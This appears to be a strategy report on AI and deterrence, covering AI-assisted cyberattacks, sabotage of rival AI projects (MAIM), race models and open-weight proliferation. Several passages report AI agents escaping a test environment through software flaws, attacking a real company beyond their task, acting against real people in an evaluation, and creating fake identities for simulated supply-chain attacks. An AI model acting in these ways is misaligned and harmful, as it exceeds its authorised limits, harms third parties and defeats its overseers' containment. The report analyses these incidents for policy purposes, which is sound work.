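On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI staff of unusual activity in the test environment, and they decided that they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several missed warnings. As a result, OpenAI was unaware for days that its agents were attacking somebody, even though it wanted them contained.

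### Recovering with an open-weight model

Hugging Face's response is some of the best evidence that widely available AI can help a victim. The language models it uses to sort security alerts helped it detect the intrusion. Its staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the attackers had done.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to DeepLearning.AI's account. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this let it finish in hours work that usually takes days, and kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It advises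 other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on short cyber tasks, but it was still good enough to investigate an attack. If this is typical, a victim doesn't need a model as good as the attacker's to investigate, as long as it can use the model it has. A government that only rents its AI already risks losing access in a crisis, and the model could also refuse to help with the investigation.

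However, Hugging Face recovered from an attack that left it with working servers, electricity and a full staff. It used GLM-5.2 to understand the intrusion, then closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. These steps restore a defence but don't provide the access to the attacker's networks that retaliation would require. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police instead of retaliating.

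The episode is also a weaker argument against closed models than it may seem, because providers could approve security teams in advance, as OpenAI already does for its most capable cyber model. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards.

### Attacks in the autumn

On 27 November Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, announced disruption to some of its online services and later confirmed that a cyberattack had caused it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government had not named a culprit when IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* was published. The Jakarta Post mentions other recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

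Regular benefit payments continued throughout, although some of the department's online services were down for days. The attackers may never have tried to stop the payments, so this is only modest evidence of resilience. Still, an attacker that wanted to cripple a government would have to stop its most essential services, and those usually have the most backup.

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving them abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects this pattern to continue, calling AI unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

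Cheap, persistent attacks on known weaknesses are a serious problem for hospitals and town councils, but they are less useful for disarming a state that has spent decades protecting a small number of networks. They could still weaken deterrence by digital retaliation, which depends on the attacker caring about the damage. A country that already suffers a steady stream of attacks will be less frightened by a threat of more, unless the new ones would be much worse.

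### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has done so in Firefox, and Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a security-testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. The attack on Hugging Face also led to repairs. The agents had escaped OpenAI's environment by exploiting a program made by JFrog. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that JFrog credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in the release notes for its new version.

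Repairs can be overtaken within days, as happened with the same program. After agents compromised it, OpenAI put protections in place on 5 and 6 July and reported the flaw the agents had used to JFrog. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents began getting past OpenAI's controls by exploiting another, previously unknown flaw in the program. Later that month agents also used a publicly known flaw that OpenAI had evidently not yet repaired on the affected machines. A leading AI laboratory can therefore fall behind on installing repairs even while its own models are finding flaws for others to fix.

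The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A simple model suggests why. Suppose a flaw becomes public, an organisation takes *r* days on average to repair it, and attackers take *a* days on average to reach that organisation. If both times vary at random in the same way as radioactive decay, the chance that the attackers arrive first is

r / (r + a).

| Average time to repair | Attackers take 60 days | Attackers take 6 days |
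|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 83% |
| 15 days | 20% | 71% |
| 6 hours | 0.4% | 4% |

If AI makes attackers ten times faster and defenders only halve their repair time, the share of organisations hit rises from 33 to 71 per cent. If defenders also become ten times faster, the share stays at 33 per cent.

Equally capable AI would speed up the search for flaws on both sides, but the defender also has to test each repair and sometimes stop a machine to install it. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the energy sector relies on many old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet, and quotes a security executive who says that older operational systems can be hard to repair. Where that is true, better AI helps the attacker more. The attacker's advantage is smaller against a short list of critical networks, whose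 owner can test repairs in advance and keep spare machines to switch to.

Even the worst case in the table leaves 17 per cent of organisations untouched. If the organisations were a state's cyber units, the surviving 17 per cent might be enough to retaliate.

### Who is to be deterred?

Deterrence assumes that someone on the other side decides whether to attack and would suffer from retaliation. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Those agents would not necessarily have considered a threat to retaliate against OpenAI.

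AISI had a similar accident. According to its account, it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access, and in a few runs they used it to act against real people. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, and that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI paused its riskiest tests and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter controls.

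Some evidence suggests that newer models keep to their instructions better. OpenAI said that in one evaluation GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also says that Astra is much less likely to take destructive actions in realistic workplace tests. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in independent tests, which OpenAI included in its documentation, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers.

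Supply-chain attacks like these reach victims through software they have chosen to install, so one success can affect thousands of organisations at once. Astra's attempts are therefore more relevant to a disarming attack than the takeover of a single company network is. But the attacks were simulated, and varied software would limit how far a real one could spread.

Threats can still influence the people who run the agents. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the July attack and stopped training it, and a government that expected to be punished for its agents' accidents would have a reason to control them. But accidents also make threats less effective at deterring deliberate attacks. Suppose state A expects a 60 per cent chance of retaliation if it attacks B, and retaliation would do it 100 units of damage. A's expected loss is then 60 if it attacks and zero if it holds back.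 If A's agents have a one-in-five chance of attacking B on their own, and B would be just as likely to retaliate, A's expected loss from holding back rises to 12, so the difference that deters A shrinks from 60 to 48.

If B instead accepted A's claim of an accident half the time, whether or not it was true, A would lose 30 by attacking deliberately and 6 by holding back, a difference of only 24. B could deter A better if it could tell accidents from deliberate attacks, but in July even OpenAI needed a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

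## Would states attack a rival's AI projects to prevent it from taking the lead?

A state might attack the data centres where a rival trains its AI, before the rival gets too far ahead for anyone to hit back effectively. The attacks considered so far aim instead at what a victim would use to hit back, such as missiles, command networks and hackers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that great powers would attack a rival's AI projects. They think the expectation of sabotage could stop any state from trying to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

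### From spying to missile strikes

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. A state that had it alone might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Rivals could not rely on the leading state's promise to use its power peacefully, and might also fear that it would lose control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded.

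In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give three reasons why they expect sabotage to work. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a great power could block it for months or years.

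Sabotage would escalate in steps. States already spy on one another's laboratories, and could move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then to physical attacks on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also lists hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating leading researchers, firing conventional missiles and, at the extreme, setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics across a continent. Starting with the mildest steps would give both governments time to negotiate.

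Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to be stable on its own. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage and to agree on how it would escalate. They suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and not fortifying them in ways that would alarm a rival. Under their proposal, states would eventually verify one another's projects, for example by tracking where chips are and letting AI systems help with inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement.

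### A threat to attack first

Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival that has not attacked anyone, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but in this report's terms it is preventive.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including clear attribution and a high chance that the means of retaliation would survive. They argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks some of these features and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because sabotage disrupts a project no matter who carries it out.

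That is a fair reply, but it means that MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. While a government that relies on nuclear deterrence wants its own missiles to be hard to destroy, one that relies on MAIM needs its rival's data centres to be easy to destroy and has to leave its own exposed in return. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which depended on neither side being able to carry out a first strike.

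Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had already questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Suppose a government values being first at 100 and the attempt costs 20. If it expects sabotage to stop the project 70 per cent of the time, the attempt is still worth 30 − 20 = 10. It would have to expect sabotage to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time for giving up to be the better choice. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, with a loss of 1,000, would make the same attempt not worthwhile even if nothing else could stop it.

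Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat would push the state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would learn what it intended. Slowing a rival down and learning its intentions are real benefits, but they fall short of deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would seek dominance whatever the risk if it faced such a response, but governments have taken bigger gambles when they thought their survival was threatened.

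### What would trigger an attack?

AI improves gradually, so a rival's progress may not give a state as clear a reason to retaliate as a nuclear attack would. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems doing fully automated research would be a clear enough line. They add that vague lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

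The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas AI can do a growing share of a laboratory's research for years with no outward sign.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why states might misjudge a rival's progress:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American rivals.
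- A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to act.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, would be working at once.
- Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to steal it, and a state that expected sabotage might spread false information to hide its progress.

Misjudging a rival's progress in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American officials might think it was about to pull ahead and sabotage a harmless project. If they missed a new model design, they might not act. The essay also warns that a government that seemed close to superintelligence would expect an attack and might strike first, an example of what Schelling called reciprocal fear.

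Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangerous, but argue that the AI race creates these dangers and that MAIM's proposals would reduce them. They say most projections have recursive self-improvement taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right that frightened governments would consider sabotage even without a written doctrine. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make a mistaken attack more likely. A government unsure of its intelligence about a rival would have one less reason to hold back.

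An agreement might make the limits clearer. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses a proposal under which treaty signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. This too assumes that outsiders could detect dangerous progress and stop it, but signatories could base the limits on things inspectors can check, such as the number of chips at a site.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

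Wildeford and Delaney think a rival's nuclear weapons might deter attacks on its data centres. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

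The history of attacks on nuclear programmes supports the sceptics. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three victims could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. No state has openly bombed the weapons laboratories of a rival that already had a secure second strike. Covert sabotage seems much more plausible, because the victim might not know who was responsible and might have good reason not to escalate.

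Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If so, he puts the chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If that happens, he puts the chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war at also 60 per cent.

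Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its proponents describe. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China's sabotage succeeds but the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgements about unprecedented events, but they show that even someone who finds the logic of sabotage fairly strong can think failure more likely than success.

Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" in claims like these, especially from people who work in AI. She compares AI to electricity, which is a general technology that improves many others, not a weapon. She expects states to find it harder to deter a rival from developing a future AI capability than from using AI in particular ways. A government would struggle to make a clear threat against something it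 can't yet describe, and a rival that built superintelligence would still have to get its armed forces to use it well. But she accepts that threats to power supplies, data centres and access to chips might influence a rival.

Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack. If he is right, governments will also have more time to think. But he acknowledges that leaders might attack if they believed a sudden change was coming, even if it wasn't.

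### A race with no second strike

The economist David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which neither state can sabotage the other. Two states are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he assumes would match or surpass people at all mental tasks. Each must decide whether to deploy it before its rival does. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *p* the chance that it is safe, and *D* the damage that each state suffers if it is not. The state that comes second gets a share *S* of the value. Going first is worth

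(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I,

and going second is worth

SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected damage, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both, because an AGI that escaped control would hurt everyone. It therefore cancels out when a state compares the two. Going first is better whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)p),

however terrible the disaster might be.

Suppose deploying an AGI lowers a state's payoff by 1, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 100, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, and the state that goes second gains nothing. If a safe AGI is worth 20 to the state that goes first, the expected payoff is 10 − 50 − 1 = −41 for going first and −50 for going second. Each state would rush to go first even though it expected to lose by doing so. They would still rush if a disaster lowered payoffs by 200, because the expected payoffs would be −91 for going first and −100 for going second. With the original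 figure of 100, states rush at an expected loss whenever a safe AGI is worth between 2 and 102, a range Tan calls the "suicide region".

He contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. If *p* is instead the chance of disarming the rival, *V* the value of doing so and *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, striking is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

With the same costs, the prize must be worth more than 102 if the chance of disarming the rival is 50 per cent, about 12 if it is 90 per cent and about 2 if it is 99 per cent. Here the damage does restrain the attacker, because a state that waits avoids it. (The formula assumes that nobody fears being attacked while waiting, so it describes a calm period better than a crisis.)

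Tan concludes that an AGI race has no credible second strike because his model assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every field. He sets *S* close to zero, which means that the winner is so far ahead that the loser keeps almost nothing. If the rivals stayed equal, each would get about half the value, and no prize would be large enough to make going first worthwhile. Tan makes the same point when he proposes treaties to share the gains.

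In his model, though, the suicide region disappears only when the shares are almost equal. With the numbers above, the second state's share has to reach 49.5 per cent. At 40 per cent, the region covers values from 10 to 170, so the states would no longer rush for a small prize but would still rush for a large one.

A loser could also retain a second strike without equal AI if its nuclear weapons survived. Suppose a state that deployed AGI first could expect retaliation that reduced its payoff by 30. Only that state would suffer the loss, so it would not cancel out, and the value needed to make going first worthwhile would rise from 2 to 62. Tan finds the same effect when he considers penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe AGI. But a threat of nuclear retaliation against a state that had merely switched on a new AI system might be hard to believe. It would be more credible if the state had begun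 using the system to disarm its rival.

Tan's analysis of monitoring is relevant to MAIM's proposals for transparency. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years away, the leading state can take its time over safety. But if they report that the rival is about to deploy AGI, the trailing state may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Under MAIM, the same report would give the trailing state a reason to attack. Accurate information is therefore most reassuring when both projects are far from success.

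### How large a gap would make attack tempting?

Delaney argues that US supremacy over China would depend on how much more capable American AI was, so reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not guarantee it. If China's AI remained nearly as good as America's, China would be unlikely to lose its independence and would have little reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might keep up by stealing model weights, and that neither country pulled far ahead between 2022 and 2025.

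Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main reason to race to superintelligence, the decisive military advantage it might bring, also gives rivals a reason to attack before the race is over. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up and neither reason would apply. The paper also notes that a rival is less likely to attack if it thinks it can win the race itself.

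These arguments show that lasting equality would remove most of the motive for prevention, but governments would also have to believe that it would last. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article pointed out that if progress accelerates, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. Suppose one state is three months ahead. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, the leader scores about 40 per cent higher than its rival. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two weeks, the leader's score is about 90 times its rival's.

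Having the same model would not remove the fear of a rival taking the lead, because the United States has the computing power to run about seven times as many AI researchers as China. Delaney points out that this gap would also be a problem for China if it tried to keep up by stealing weights.

A state that is behind could steal a rival's model instead of sabotaging its AI projects, since theft also narrows the gap. Better security at American laboratories could therefore make physical attacks more likely, by removing the least violent way for a rival to catch up. The same security would also keep model weights from terrorists, which is why few governments would want to give it up.

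Equal AI capability between the United States and China would also do little to reassure a third nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models.

Equal rivals might also attack each other's projects to get ahead. If both are three months from a breakthrough, the one that destroys the other's data centres could reach it alone. The main deterrent would be the victim's ability to destroy the attacker's data centres in return. MAIM between equals therefore needs a second-strike capability, although Hendrycks and Khoja say that it doesn't depend on retaliation. Missiles would usually survive an attack on data centres, but hacking teams might be unable to retaliate if the AI they relied on ran in the same buildings. If both sides planned to retaliate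 by hacking, each would then have a reason to strike first.

### Should states protect their data centres?

Protecting a missile makes a first strike less attractive. Mazarr would apply the same logic to AI by hiding, dispersing, fortifying and duplicating the systems it depends on, so that nobody could expect a preventive attack to succeed. He would combine this with formal promises not to attack and better intelligence on rivals' progress. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also propose making the AI industry more resilient. Their proposals in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* are inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War.

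Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secret, heavily fortified race would cause panic. If nobody can stop a project, a rival that fears the result has only drastic options left. According to Delaney, those who favour MAIM should put data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of security, while those who would rather the United States raced ahead should fortify data centres early, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation for any attack.

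An invented example shows what each side of the debate gets right. State B fears that there is a 70 per cent chance of State A's lead becoming decisive, in which case B would lose 100 units. If B attacked A's data centres with missiles, it would lose 40 units to retaliation. The attack would have a 70 per cent chance of stopping A's project if the data centres were exposed, but only a 35 per cent chance if they were in bunkers. If B waits, it can still attack later, provided it notices in time that the lead is becoming decisive.

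| Situation | Expected loss if B attacks now | Expected loss if B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres exposed, B certain to notice in time | 61 | 49 |
| Data centres exposed, B notices half the time | 61 | 60 |
| Data centres exposed, B notices a quarter of the time | 61 | 65 |
| Bunkers under construction | 61 | 70 |
| Bunkers finished | 86 | 70 |

If the data centres are exposed and B can see its rival's progress clearly, B does best to wait, because it may never need to attack. This is the strongest argument for MAIM. Waiting loses its advantage if B expects to notice that progress less than about 43 per cent of the time, so critics who doubt that states can observe one another's progress are challenging the most important assumption.

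Once A's bunkers are finished, they also make waiting the better choice for B, as Mazarr expects. But while A is still building them, B is losing its chance to attack, so attacking now looks better than waiting. Building the bunkers could therefore start the war they were meant to prevent, although A would be safer once they were complete.

The size of this danger depends on how likely B thinks a decisive lead is. If B put the chance at only 10 per cent, it would lose at least 43 by attacking now and at most 10 by waiting, whether or not A was building bunkers. Equal rivals could therefore protect their data centres fairly safely while both still expected to stay equal. If they waited until one seemed about to pull ahead, the work would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

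An attack could also cause the dispersal it was meant to prevent. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear work. A state whose data centres had been bombed would probably rebuild them somewhere harder to find. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might train models across many ordinary sites, leaving no single target worth bombing.

States could try dispersing only the machines they need for cyber defence and retaliation, while leaving their largest training centres exposed. They would keep a second strike without hiding an attempt to pull ahead. But this would become harder if AI took over AI research, because the protected machines could also run the AI systems doing that research.

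## Does deterrence hold when very many actors have the same AI?

Deterrence was hard to keep stable between two nuclear superpowers, and many more actors could have the same AI, since anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model. Mark Zuckerberg thinks it is safer for many people to have it. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026, he says that if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, that person could probably break into almost any system. But if everyone had one, he argues, all systems would become safer than they are today, because people would use it to harden and update them.

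### The case for universal access

Zuckerberg makes the same point about courts. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He thinks competing interests check one another in the same way throughout society, and that the greatest danger is a single company, government or AI that nobody can check. Mike Masnick of Techdirt shares his worry about centralised AI but calls him the last person to trust with the alternative.

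The thought experiment makes a good case against a monopoly, because a lone holder of such a tool could attack anyone without fear of retaliation in kind. But it compares only the extremes of one holder and 8 billion, so it doesn't show that each additional holder makes the world safer.

Zuckerberg's argument also depends on targets fixing their weaknesses so that attacks fail, which is different from attackers holding back because they fear a second strike. The closest thing to a real test came in 2017, when the Shadow Brokers published the Windows hacking tool later used in WannaCry, making it available to everyone at once. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it, and NotPetya was still spreading partly with the same tool in June. AI could install patches faster, but only on systems where someone allows it to.

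The comparison with lawyers also has a weakness. A court has a judge, and neither side can disable the other's lawyer before the trial, whereas a cyber conflict may begin with one side disabling the other's defences.

### More computing power for the defenders

Later in the essay, Zuckerberg gives a separate reason for confidence. Police and armed forces have more weapons and better intelligence than criminals, and he expects them to have more computing power too, so that they get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". He also expects them to have better models in some cases. If defenders win because they own more chips, a society in which everyone had the same capability would lose that protection.

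It also assumes that people agree on who the defenders are. They mostly do within a country that has a police force and courts. But the American and Chinese governments each consider themselves the defender, and whichever has more computing power also has an advantage in attack.

Extra computing power helps a defender more when it has fewer different pieces of software to protect. Suppose a national agency has 100 times the computing power of a criminal group and protects 1,000 organisations. If each organisation runs its own software, the agency can devote only a tenth as much computing power to each as the group can to the one it attacks. If they all run the same ten products, the agency can devote ten times as much to each product as the group can, and each repair protects every organisation. This is the best version of Zuckerberg's case, and it explains why he stresses widely used open-source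 software. But a flaw the agency misses in any of the ten products exposes all 1,000 organisations.

Zuckerberg also cites companies such as Hugging Face, which he says used open models to patch vulnerabilities. But Hugging Face says it used the model mainly to work out what its attackers had done.

### Replies to Zuckerberg

*Balance of terror*, by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replies in Open Forum to a version of the argument published in the *Wall Street Journal*. Wroe compares the argument to the claim that more guns in good hands make a society safer. He writes that people made careers during the Cold War out of working out a stable strategy for what were largely two players, while Zuckerberg's plan would have 8.3 billion.

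Wroe's more practical worry is that, even if universal access ended in a stable balance, the world might first have to go through a period of "cyber and other security carnage". Zuckerberg partly concedes this, since he wants laboratories to give governments unfinished versions of new models to help them harden critical systems early.

An episode in October 2026 supports both men's views. According to Fraternité's *Le techno-utopisme de l’IA et les menaces apocalyptiques détournent l’attention des méfaits*, an opinion piece in French, the security company Wiz used AI tools from Google and OpenAI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of the web. The developers quickly published a fix. Attempted break-ins then multiplied because the announcement had shown attackers where to look, and the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments temporarily took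 some official websites offline. Defenders found the flaws first, as Zuckerberg would predict, but this did not prevent the disruption.

Wroe also thinks it telling that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his strategy. In the August essay, Zuckerberg doesn't want to restrict biological knowledge, but he does want governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials and to approve cures faster. Wroe's point therefore holds in a weaker form, because Zuckerberg too relies on restriction where defence is difficult. Wroe also denies that monopoly is the only alternative to open access. He wants elected governments to regulate access for everyone, including themselves.

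Yank-Jacobs (2026) objects in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that universal access to AI would empower everyone, "good, evil, or ambivalent". He also points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. Under Zuckerberg's plan, people would get a free version and bid in an auction for more computing power, so access would be universal but unequal.

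Yank-Jacobs calls the result a "war of all against all", a phrase from Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes thought people were dangerous to one another partly because they were equal. Even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or with help, so nobody was safe and it was reasonable to strike first. Schelling later made much the same argument about two gunmen with identical revolvers.

### Waltz, Sagan and the spread of nuclear weapons

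Strategists had a similar dispute about nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that their gradual spread would make war less likely, because governments would not attempt conquest if they might lose their cities. He thought a small arsenal would deter a larger one as long as the attacker could not be sure of destroying all of it.

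Waltz set three conditions, however. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what might be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to launch it by accident or without permission. He expected new nuclear states to meet these conditions fairly easily, because warheads are small and easy to hide.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubted that the armed forces in charge of the weapons would meet those conditions. He argued that officers are more likely than civilians to favour preventive war, and in the early 1950s some senior American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. Military organisations also have accidents and follow routines that can leave their forces open to attack.

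In one of his examples, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm that sounded at an airfield in Wisconsin was the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

History has not settled the argument between Waltz and Sagan. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, but even if the risk had been nearly 4 per cent a year, there would have been about a one-in-20 chance of avoiding one for that long. India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz's side could point out that the fighting stayed limited, and Sagan's that Pakistan's army started it when the country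 already had nuclear weapons.

### What carries over to AI

Waltz was writing about nuclear weapons spreading slowly to a few states, and he thought a rapid spread would be worse. Only nine states have them 81 years after the first test. Anyone who wants an open-weight model can download it on the day of its release.

A missile attack is also easier to trace than an AI attack. Radar and satellites can track a missile back to the country that fired it, whereas an attacker can run an AI agent on rented servers in an uninvolved country.

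Governments have cities, armies and their own survival to lose. Some other actors with the same AI have less to lose, but companies can still go bankrupt and criminals can still go to prison. A small group in hiding, however, may own nothing that its victim could reach.

The superpowers also had time to make their forces safe from a first strike. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), reports the common view among strategists that both had reasonably secure second strikes by the mid-1960s, some 15 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Until then, American war plans leaned much more towards pre-emption. A state that downloads a new model gains its attacking capability at once, but may need years to build spare servers and hidden backups and to learn to work without networks.

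Sagan's objections carry over to AI better than Waltz's argument does, because they apply to any organisation that handles something dangerous. OpenAI employs some of the world's leading AI experts, and its agents still broke into another company without OpenAI knowing. If many actors held the same model, some would be much less careful than OpenAI.

Waltz's argument still fits the nuclear states, which would keep their submarines if everyone had AI. A nuclear state could therefore still deter other governments from very destructive attacks, even if it could do little about anonymous ones.

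### More actors, more chances of attack

If each of 20 actors independently has a 2 per cent chance of attacking someone in a given year, the chance that nobody attacks that year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The chance of at least one attack is therefore about 33 per cent.

| Number of actors | Chance of some attack in a year, at 2% each | Risk each must stay below to keep the total at 4% |
|---|---|---|
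| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.02% |

For 20 actors to be as peaceful as two, each would have to be ten times as restrained, and it is not obvious that they would be. Two actors form only one pair that could quarrel, while 20 form 190, each with its own grievances. But an actor facing 19 others may be more cautious than one with a single rival.

Actors that all have the same model are unlikely to act independently, because a new flaw or version reaches them all at once. Suppose each of 20 actors has a 20 per cent chance of attacking in the same one year out of ten and never attacks otherwise, which averages 2 per cent a year. At least one attack then occurs in about 10 per cent of years, compared with about 33 per cent if the actors were independent and had the same average. But in a bad year four actors attack on average, which may overwhelm the defenders and make it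 harder to tell who did what.

The arithmetic matters for attacks that could cripple a country, but not for minor cyberattacks, which criminals and spies carry out every day. Nobody has good estimates of how likely a crippling attack is.

### Would bystanders punish an attacker?

Having many actors could also make attack less tempting, because an attacker that completely disabled its victim would still face everyone else. This is a serious restraint in nuclear war because attacking uses up missiles. A state that fired 1,000 single-warhead missiles at an equal rival might destroy 800 of the rival's missiles, but it would have none left, and a third state with only 50 could then threaten it freely.

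An attacker can reuse its AI, so the same weights and servers could attack one country in the morning and another in the afternoon. But an attack can reveal the software flaws it exploits, which gives the attacker a reason to hit every target at once, before anyone repairs them. Doing that with missiles would take a vast arsenal, whereas one software flaw might be enough if all the targets run the same products.

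Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one rival's means of retaliation. Its chance of disabling all its rivals' means of retaliation depends on whether they share a weakness.

| Number of actors | Everyone has separate weaknesses | Everyone shares one weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 66% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 90% |

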